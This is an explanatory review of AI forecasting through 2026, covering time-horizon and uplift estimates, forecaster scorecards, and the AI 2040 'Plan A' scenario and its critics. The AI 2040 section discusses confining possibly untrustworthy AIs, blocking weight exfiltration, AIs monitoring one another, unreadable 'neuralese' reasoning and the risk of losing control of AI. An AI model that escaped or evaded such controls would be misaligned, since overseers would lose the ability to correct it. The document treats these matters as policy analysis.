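METR's time horizon measurements caused most of the change in April. An enlarged task set showed a faster trend, and the results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 fit it. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

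A rough calculation separates the two changes. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour. With 2,000 working hours in a year, a three-year horizon is 12.6 doublings away, which takes 69 months at the old rate and 50 at Kokotajlo's new one. Lowering the target to one year reduces this to 44 months. The measured trend therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the change, and his opinion of one model for the rest. (The real model gives earlier dates because its doublings get shorter and AI helps with the research.)

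The team also noticed that coding agents were selling well. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies still predicted automated research sooner than the team did, but the team gave their opinions little weight.

### Adding uplift and revenue

By August, the team wanted a method that didn't depend on time horizons. As Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explained, nobody knew what horizon an AC would need, or even whether any finite one would do. Their preferred replacement was labour uplift, which is how many times faster people would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so they assumed that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. For coding, this gives:

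months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, 20 at the AC and a doubling time of 5 months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings or 21 months, so the AC arrives in May 2028. People disagreed widely about today's uplift, but the disagreement matters less than one might expect:

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Doublings needed | AC arrives |
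|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | The higher of two estimates from a METR trial | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | Average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The estimates of how much AI adds differ fifteenfold between the first and last rows, but the dates are only 20 months apart. The doubling time matters more, since changing it from five months to ten would turn Kokotajlo's 21 months into 42.

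Kokotajlo's evidence for the doubling time came mostly from Anthropic's surveys of its own employees, in which the average uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, doubling about every two months. Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the last survey, was ahead of the company's usual trend, and correcting for this gives 3.5 months. He settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who thought the growth was slower. Employees of an AI company probably exaggerate how much AI helps them. If they always exaggerate by the same proportion, this doesn't affect the doubling time, so the surveys are better evidence of how fast the uplift is growing than of how large it is.

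For the third method, the team plotted the leading company's revenue against the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the best models were gaining about 15 points a year. They then had to guess, without precedent, how much a company with an AC would earn.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for each method and all three methods use the same model of how fast effective compute grows. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, though Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before setting his inputs.

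The three forecasters still disagreed greatly about how late the AC might be. Kokotajlo gave it a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070. Lifland lengthened his forecast to allow for mistakes in the model, as he had in 2025, when the old model's date proved too early. He also thought a shortage of training data might slow progress.

The authors also discovered that they had been answering different questions. Some had assumed that governments wouldn't slow AI down, although their written explanations implied that their forecasts allowed for a slowdown. From August, all the forecasts assumed that progress would be as fast as technically feasible. Some of the changes in the table of medians may therefore reflect the change of question, though the authors didn't say how much.

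### Why METR's productivity trial broke down

The lowest estimate of uplift came from METR, which had tried to measure it with an experiment. Experienced open-source programmers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In early 2025, AI made the tasks take 19% longer. METR started a second experiment that August with newer tools and more people. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that the results were no longer reliable:

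| Experiment | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | Original group | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| From August 2025 | 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Some programmers refused to join METR's study because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people too. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Others ran several AI agents at once, so nobody could tell how long any one task had taken.

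Holding tasks back from the experiment can hide most of AI's effect. Imagine a programmer with ten tasks that would take equally long without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves her 20% of her time overall. If she keeps three of those four out of the experiment, the measured saving is only 7%.

METR thought AI was probably speeding these programmers up by early 2026 and that its new figures were likely too low. This problem gets worse as AI improves, because the people who gain most from it are the least willing to stop using it. The figures are still useful as a rough minimum, which is how Kokotajlo used them. But much of the case for an early AC now rested on staff surveys, and METR's first experiment had shown that programmers judge their own speed badly.

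### What larger groups expected

Few forecasters outside the AI Futures Project expected anything this soon. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting, and 10 superforecasters, whether progress would triple in speed. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* defined this as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year over those six years, it would have to grow about 1.5 million-fold in two.

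The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups then forecast again, supposing that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. AI outperforming people on day-long tasks would have given the forecasters little new information, because many already expected it by 2027.

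The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap, as the superforecasters could imagine much faster AI research without a transformed world. With only 18 participants, the percentages mean little, but the pattern matches the dispute between Kokotajlo and those who believe in slow diffusion.

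The institute also runs a much larger survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute initially announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of events. A forecaster who was certain of moderate progress but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid would also have answered 23%. After readers pointed out the error, the institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*.

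In April and May 2026, the panel forecast whether and when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as they do. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming this happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

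The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Including that chance moves the median to the late 2050s, nearly thirty years after Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI. The two standards are similar, so the definitions explain little of the gap.

The same experts expected large effects somewhat sooner. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would be at least as important as agriculture, the institute's example of a "technology of the millennium". Among the 264 respondents who had also answered the question nine months earlier, both experts and superforecasters had raised their estimates, with superforecasters raising theirs by about twice as much.

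The panel's median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon nearly that long, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, but if the 80% horizon kept doubling every 129 days, as the 50% horizon had, it would pass eight hours around November 2026.

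### Todd's scorecard

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and anyone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have predicted well.

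Todd had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so he scored himself too:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

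Todd had expected more than most of the panel on both benchmarks. He did better on time horizons, forecasting six hours, but may have been too optimistic about revenue.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everybody. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve an open problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list, which offers $1 million for each of seven problems. Their median answer was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one of the seven in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who had predicted such progress, and Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

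Todd gave two reasons for his errors. He hadn't known whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also underestimated small gains at low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and the same rate of progress then takes a score from 10% to 20%, not to 12%.

If most forecasters predicted too little progress on a dozen benchmarks because they all made the first mistake, expecting the fast trend to fade, those misses should count as one mistake. Some earlier forecasts had overestimated progress. Respondents to a survey about 2025 predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best model scored 81%. The same people underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* concluded that forecasters as a whole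 shouldn't change their views much in response to having overshot. "Almost everyone underestimated it" is therefore true of the forecasts Todd checked, but not of forecasts in general.

### Checking AI 2027 against events

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario in February 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that events had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The least accurate benchmark prediction was for SWE-bench Verified. The scenario predicted that the top score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

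The 65% is an average across categories. Counting every prediction equally raises it to 75%, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, where the scenario was mostly on schedule. The authors preferred to average by category because they cared more about what AI could do than about the chips behind it. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the speed of a typical run of the old timelines model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, so the model was about right on this measure. They were growing at only 0.66 times the speed of the curve in the flawed graph that titotal had found, so anyone who judged *AI 2027* by that graph, its most widely shared picture, would have called it too fast.

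The uplift prediction scored lowest. *AI 2027* was published before METR's first experiment found a slowdown, and its authors later concluded that they had overestimated uplift in early 2025. Their revised estimate of how much AI helped researchers in late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of them said that the low score mostly reflected this correction to the starting level rather than slow growth since.

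Most of the descriptions of 2025 were accurate. Companies advertised agents that could book a trip or order a meal, few people used them, and coding agents quietly became valuable. The largest error was the size of the leading American company's lead over its rivals, which was predicted to be three to nine months but was at most two.

In the scenario, the takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends after 32. At 65% of that pace, it would begin after 32 months and end after 49, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. The method's obvious weakness is its assumption that a scenario which was roughly right about chatbots and revenue will also be roughly right about superintelligence, apart from its speed.

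In August, they raised the estimate to 70–90%. They had left out some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which were among the worst misses, so part of the improvement probably came from leaving those out. Revenue had pulled further ahead of the scenario. Todd points out that the scenario's leading company earned $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. China hadn't merged its AI projects or visibly made them a national priority, both of which it does in the scenario by mid-2026. Like *What 2026 looks like*, the forecast was more accurate about technology and business than about governments.

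### Had progress itself sped up?

If forecasters had underestimated AI progress, it might have been accelerating, or they might have misjudged a steady trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration in April using four measures. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It then checked how well each curve predicted the following six months, so a curve that only fitted past results would do badly. It repeated the process after adding one more result each time.

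The ECI, METR's 50% time horizon and an index of mathematics tests had all sped up since 2023. Two separate straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for all other models. (For time horizons, a straight line means steady doubling.) The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning puzzles called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each puzzle and no outside tools, and companies haven't trained them for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

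In the oldest dispute about the *AI 2027* calculation, titotal had argued that the speed-up might be a switch to a faster steady rate, which is what the two straight lines describe. But several curves that keep bending upwards fit almost as well, so the test can't rule out Lifland's view either. Progress sped up when companies found a new way to train models, which suggests that the new method was the cause, rather than AI speeding up its own development. All three measures also consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and progress elsewhere may have been slower.

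On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two. In the spring, Todd calculated that its 80% time horizon should therefore be about six hours, and called this a key thing to watch. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes, about half that but still twice the previous record. Todd had thought the most likely explanations for the ECI jump were a fluke or an unusually large training run, and the result fits either better than it fits a self-sustaining loop.

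### From benchmarks to later milestones

A good record of predicting benchmark scores is a reason to trust someone's forecasts of next year's scores, but how much it should count on superintelligence depends on why people disagree about it. Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 had also tended to predict higher benchmark scores, so high scores count somewhat in their favour. But someone can expect the same scores and have much longer timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to what AI can do in real jobs. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, which Ege Erdil helped to found. A result also can't show which of two people is right if both predicted it. Todd and most of the panel rightly expected no large effect on growth or employment by 2026, but this doesn't help decide between *AI 2027* and Narayanan and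 Kapoor, since neither had predicted one.

Most of the forecasts that people could score by October 2026 concerned coding, mathematics and revenue from coding tools, which belong to the first stage of the AI Futures Model. There was far less evidence about research taste, on which the later stages depend. Halstead mentioned preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' taste, but only on tasks whose answers a program can verify. Someone who doubts that taste improves as quickly as coding could accept every number in Todd's table and still expect a slow takeoff.

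Evidence about AI's contribution to research bears more directly on the dispute. The superforecasters in METR's pilot more than doubled their estimated probability of a rapid acceleration when they imagined AI winning at month-long research projects. No benchmark score had led them to do that. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario in February, they guessed that at the end of 2026 it would still be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027. By November, after METR had estimated how much AI was speeding up research at one company, Lifland and colleagues thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

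## July 2026: AI 2040, a scenario written as a recommendation

On 9 July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, its advice on what governments should do about the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it. Four months later, they concluded that such a system would probably arrive in 2027. Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, was new to the group's scenarios. Scott Alexander wrote parts of the text but stayed off the list of authors, partly so that he could discuss it more freely.

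The story starts in a world much like the one in *AI 2027*, then follows a deal between the United States and China year by year to 2040. Larsen told Axios that the aim was to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

### Which parts are predictions

The AI Futures Project calls the scenario "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". Only the plan's effects are forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, distinguishes the American government's choices from those of other countries. The American government makes only good choices, including proposing the deal, because the authors decided that it would. Every other country does what the authors think it really would do, which includes cheating and, in China's case, accepting the deal.

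Richard Ngo, who criticised drafts for the team, objected that readers can't easily tell which events are goals and which are included for realism. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that many readers had the same trouble. In reply, Larsen pointed to a supplement that separates the two.

Most of the predictions in *AI 2040* will probably never be tested, because they apply only if governments adopt the plan. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* reports that the scenario's authors put the chance of adoption at 3–15% and the chance of an uncontrolled race at 25–50%. Like other conditional forecasts, the predictions would also be hard to score if governments adopted only half the plan.

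Readers can check AI 2040 now by looking at the claims that don't depend on anyone adopting its recommendations. The authors expect AI companies to build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years, and AI to dominate the 2028 US presidential election. They think investigators could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips worldwide. They also think equipment for monitoring data centres could be ready in one or two years, which engineers can test without a treaty.

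### The deal and the decade after it

In the scenario, more alarms like the one over Anthropic's Claude Mythos convince American officials that they are losing control of events. They can't slow down alone, because China would carry on. In 2029 the new US president proposes joint regulation. China agrees because it shares some of the fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

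Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to hold even if both try to cheat. The deal in AI 2040 relies on tracking chips, which few companies can design and even fewer factories can make. Inspectors at the factories check that new chips go only to licensed customers. The largest existing data centres use as much electricity as a city, so they are hard to hide, and most of the other chips can be traced through sales records. The two countries then move nearly all of them to licensed sites, where each can monitor what the other is running.

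Inside those sites, a ceiling limits how capable AI may be, and both countries raise it at the same pace. Private companies still train and sell the models. All AI research is public, so dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. In the mid-2030s, development stops when AIs are about as good as the best human experts, and billions of copies of these AIs work on alignment.

AI 2040 relies on confinement and monitoring because these AIs might not be trustworthy. The sites' network connections are so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, AIs from rival companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour, and people read the models' reasoning. Around 2040, once everyone is confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer", which includes the final say over nuclear weapons. Elected leaders keep control of ordinary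 policy. Superintelligence follows soon after, ten years later than in the story without a deal.

Alexander gives three main reasons for not going slower:

- Treaties decay. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
- A country that hid 1.5% of the chips could reach an intelligence explosion in secret, though the team calculates that this would take more than a decade.
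- Chips and algorithms keep improving. Once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, no inspector can find every place where someone might be doing it.

If a deal has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 57% chance of lasting eleven years and an 8% chance of lasting fifty. The authors therefore have good reason to want a finishing date, but even on their eleven-year schedule the deal would have about a 43% chance of collapsing.

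### Plans B, C, D and S

The scenario compares the deal with four other things the United States might do:

| Plan | Short name | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | Coordinated slowdown | A verified deal with China |
| B | Fight China | America sabotages foreign projects to gain time |
| C | Burn the lead | The leading developer spends its lead on safety work |
| D | Race | Companies continue at full speed |
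| S | Shut it all down | Governments stop frontier development |

The authors think Plan D would probably end with people losing control of AI. If the companies did align their systems, a tiny group, or even one person, would command the world's only superintelligences for some months. They also doubt that the winner of the race would have much of a lead or give it up voluntarily, which counts against Plan C too.

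Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, defends Plan C as a backup in case the world fails to get a global pause. Under this plan, safety-minded companies would stop just short of superintelligence and use whatever lead they had, perhaps two months or six, to study alignment with the most advanced AIs available. He calls this dangerous but can't think of much better if the race continues. Preparing for Plan A requires public awareness and monitoring equipment, while preparing for Plan C requires careful companies to be well ahead and have good alignment teams. Persuading a careful company to drop out of the race may therefore help Plan A a little but damage Plan C a lot.

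A six-month lead is one-twentieth of the decade in Plan A, so Plan C, like the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, works only if researchers solve alignment quickly.

### Writing a plan out to find its faults

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published by the AI Futures Project nine months earlier, describes the group's method, which is to try to write a detailed, plausible story in which a policy makes the world better and note where the story becomes hard to believe. The group says that many proposals fail this test. It thinks advocates rarely try it because they might embarrass their own policy, and because testing a rival's takes a lot of work for little gain. Larsen says nobody has publicly worked through a competing plan in nearly as much depth as AI 2040.

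Authors who apply the method to their own plan can save it by writing in a convenient event, so a critic often learns more from applying the method than they do. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson, who built the compute-centric takeoff model, supplied most of what a critic needs to test the plan's deterrent.

The deterrent is "mutually assured compute destruction". America puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips stop working unless China keeps sending them encrypted messages. China puts its data centres in Canada on the same terms. If either country breaks the deal, the other destroys the violator's chips.

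How fast a cheat could move depends on how many chips there are. The plan pauses software progress around 2030, but the stock of compute keeps growing, about a hundredfold by 2033 and a hundredfold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If it would have lasted a year in 2030, then:

| Deal collapses in | Compute, relative to 2030 | Speed-up | Length of the explosion |
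|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | A year |
| 2033 | 100 | 5² = 25 | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 5⁴ = 625 | About 14 hours |

If Chinese monitors saw an American site drawing more power than its declared work needed in 2033, they might take two days to rule out a faulty meter, and their leaders might take two more to decide what to do. By then, more than a quarter of the intelligence explosion might be over, and the Americans might have copied the new model and its algorithms to somewhere safe.

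Bombing America's data centres would also not be enough for China. America's chip factories could replace the data centres, and its robots could replace the factories, so China would have to destroy the factories and robots as well. America would do the same to China, and both would lose most of their physical economies. China would also end up weaker relative to America, because each country would still have stored chips that the other can't reach, in proportion to the balance of compute before the deal. In 2040, China would go from having more than half as much compute as America to having a tenth.

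If China does nothing, it loses none of this immediately. During the Cold War, fear of retaliation stopped each side from attacking, but here it would stop China from punishing the cheat. A "verified slowdown" therefore depends on more than verification. The deterrent works only if both governments stay convinced, through several changes of leader, that a fast intelligence explosion would probably be a catastrophe for everyone.

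Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but it would also make mistakes irreversible. Even if the system gave a false alarm once in a hundred years on average, there would be about a 7% chance of one between 2033 and 2040, and the resulting strikes would destroy most of two economies.

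### Chips first or software first

The table may exaggerate the speed. One reader, commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, pointed out that some steps take a fixed time however many chips there are. If those steps make up a tenth of the year's work, the explosion can't take less than about five weeks. The estimate of a fivefold speed-up from ten times the chips allows for diminishing returns, but not for a minimum time. This is another form of the old dispute about bottlenecks, and here the sceptics' answer would make the plan safer, because five weeks would give a government time to think.

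Davidson would rather freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly, so that a country that broke the deal would have much less to work with. But adding compute is probably a safer way to make AI more capable than improving software, because a large model can reason in readable English, while a small one may need the unreadable "neuralese" of *AI 2027*. Better software also leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do.

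He isn't sure which approach is safer, but thinks governments should begin with software because they could change their minds. They can build more data centres later, but would find it very hard to demolish thousands of valuable ones after discovering that monitoring doesn't work. This is a strong argument, and it doesn't depend on the exact speed of an explosion.

The harm from the extra chips also depends on what would happen without the plan. If an ordinary intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster hardly matters. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an intelligence explosion, the plan could create the danger it is meant to avoid. So people who are fairly optimistic about AI should worry most about this part of the plan.

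Davidson's other large worry is that the plan strengthens China, which gets nearly equal compute and all the published algorithms. If the deal broke down, China would be much better placed to win the race, and he thinks that could lead to a global dictatorship. He still sympathises with the plan overall, since he expects it to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship.

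### Should all AI research be public?

Ajeya Cotra, whose biological anchors had been the usual basis for timelines, considers openness the "beating heart" of the plan. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes a rule under which anyone could see roughly anything any AI researcher can see, such as training code and model designs, and run any experiment a researcher can run. Governments would look at the research, discuss whatever worried them, and perhaps agree to ban it.

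This solves a problem in *AI 2027*, where the ten people on the oversight committee voted on evidence that one company had produced. With open research, outside scientists could repeat the experiment that had alarmed the safety team. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who disagrees with parts of the plan, liked its push for openness because safety measures often restrict the best models to laboratories, governments and chosen partners.

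Publishing everything also helps cheats. Companies have to publish even the algorithms that governments then ban, so a secret project or a country that broke the deal could use them all immediately without having to develop them. The agreement can survive this only while dangerous AI still needs a great many chips, and each published improvement that lets a model run on fewer chips shortens that period. The plan calls for more openness than most proposals for a long pause, but that openness makes a long pause harder to sustain.

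Critics have also disagreed about whether the rules are too strict or too loose. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, said that the plan "bakes in too much" and leaves little room for trial and error. The team's reply, *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, says the opposite is true. Responding to another critique, a team member said the team had argued about how much structure to impose and chose research transparency and the threat to destroy compute, leaving governments to muddle through the rest case by case. Both descriptions are partly right, because the plan is strict about where chips go but vague about who decides what may run on them.

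### Should governments stop altogether?

The authors sympathise with Plan S but don't recommend it, because they think a total halt would be harder to win support for and would break down sooner. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has long advocated stopping, called *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but he doubts that it would work. He expects people who study alignment with the help of AIs to settle on wrong answers, when the right one is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods. The attempt might still produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

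MIRI researchers had already proposed such a halt in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries could join. The treaty would cap the computation used in a training run, track AI chips, and prohibit research that could lead towards superintelligence or make compliance harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI. The researchers admitted that governments did not yet have the political will for the treaty.

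The two proposals share most of their mechanisms, including chip tracking and inspections by countries that don't trust each other. They differ most over research. The treaty stops dangerous research, which requires watching what scientists do. Plan A makes the research public and controls the large computers needed to use it. This is less intrusive but lets algorithms keep improving.

Plan A offers people growing benefits and an end date, which gives them reasons to stay in the deal. A halt has to last much longer, but it leaves fewer new chips and banned techniques available when it fails. The AI Futures Project is probably right that voters would tire of a ban with no benefits. But it has not shown that a ban would be more dangerous than its own Plan A in the year of collapse, and Davidson's figures suggest the opposite.

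A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* had a simpler reason to doubt the date, and argued that millions of AIs as good as top experts would surely produce superintelligence within a few years, despite the treaty. The answer is that projects outside the agreement would have very little compute. But the legal projects have most of the world's chips, so holding them to the ceiling depends entirely on the monitors noticing when one goes over it.

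### How much has to go right

When Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research first read the scenario, he thought too many improbable things had to go right. He later decided that this reflected how hard the problem was, and that the plan was the best available. Mowshowitz argues that any good plan to change the world involves causing things that would otherwise be unlikely.

A forecast with a 5% chance of coming true is a poor forecast, but a plan with the same odds may still be worth pursuing if success is valuable enough and failing along the way does little harm. Greenblatt says the plan in AI 2040 meets the second condition, since verification and strong transparency alone would achieve a good deal and a worse version could grow into a better one. But Davidson fears a version that has the growing stock of chips and lacks a credible deterrent. Whether adopting part of the plan is better than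 adopting none of it therefore depends on which parts governments adopt first.

Several critics found the politics harder to believe than the technology. One doubted that Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centres in their country, especially if the site was chosen because America could easily bomb it. Others expect that China would accept equality with America but not a lasting second place, and that America would insist on being first. The scenario does shift the balance of compute over time, giving China 20% of the world's total and America 35% by 2040.

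A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that its list of plans leaves out a government takeover of the AI companies. The reader argued that if voters fear AI and dislike the companies, a president could take them over. Wartime production law might allow it, and it would be easier to campaign on than a treaty with China. The reader added that the United States has taken drastic measures before, such as banning alcohol. The omission matters because the scenario begins with an election about AI.

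Mowshowitz answers most of these doubts with the example of COVID-19. In January 2020, few people would have believed that governments would soon close most businesses and hand out trillions in cash. He is right that a crisis can bring about what seemed impossible, but a crisis can just as easily lead to Plan B or a takeover of the companies. The example is therefore a reason to have plans ready, but only a weak reason to expect this one to happen.

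### Would people want to live in it?

The economy changes drastically in the decade before superintelligence. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, say that the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s. Everyone receives a "citizen's dividend", which Alexander says rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Robot factories and the most powerful technologies stay inside closely monitored special economic zones.

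Many critics don't believe the scenario's growth forecasts. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, geohot (2026) draws on his experience making a hardware product about as complex as a phone. Suppliers send the wrong part, devices fail after twenty minutes, making a chip takes three months, and a cheap shipment from China takes three weeks by boat however clever the buyer is. Mowshowitz accepts that the forecasts are optimistic but agrees with the journalist Shakeel Hashim that slower growth wouldn't much change the recommendations.

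"AI 2040" rejects a complete halt partly because people need to see benefits to keep supporting the deal. If the dividend stayed near $25,000 while AI took most white-collar jobs, voters could stop supporting the deal well before 2040, so a low dividend might matter more than the scenario allows.

The writer Ramez Naam objects to the controls themselves, which he says violate at least the spirit of the American constitution's protections for speech and privacy. He grants that the authors mean to prevent authoritarian rule, but thinks they have written "a recipe for authoritarianism" to fight a danger he considers made up. Mowshowitz replies that free countries already accept heavy restrictions, from tax reporting to lockdowns, and that Naam compares the plan with an imaginary future in which AI races ahead and nothing goes seriously wrong. This reply is fair if superintelligence is near,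 but if it isn't, Naam's comparison is roughly correct and people would give up an enormous amount for very little benefit.

The handover in 2040 worries people who accept everything before it. Ngo would like a slower one, and Mowshowitz says the authors would too. Once AIs have the final say over weapons, people can't easily regain control if the alignment research was wrong. One author conceded that making AIs wise enough for the largest moral questions may be very difficult, and regretted not thinking and writing about it more carefully. Another reader complained that people in the story treat the AIs as enemies until the very end and then expect them to be generous.

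Since July the group has published tentative proposals for domestic regulation and a one-page summary of its policies. Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

Vitalik Buterin, who had criticised the ending of *AI 2027*, thinks most of the disagreement over *AI 2040* is about timelines. He would oppose the plan if he were sure that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to supporting it if he were sure that superintelligence was coming in 2030, but he is sure of neither. He suggests that the two sides agree now on a list of events, such as unemployment above 25%, and become much more open to a pause if enough of them happen by a set date. Each side could accept this because it expects to be proved right. Mowshowitz likes the idea but questions whether anyone would keep the promise, since people have crossed many earlier red lines with little thought. The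 list would also need signs from inside the AI companies, since unemployment would rise too late to serve as a warning if *AI 2027* is right.

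## Summer and autumn 2026: calls from inside the industry to slow down

Nineteen days after the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the American government to help build the means of slowing AI down. By mid-September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had all endorsed slower development. Despite the timing, most of what the people involved wrote and said points to causes other than the scenarios.

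### June and July: asking for the option

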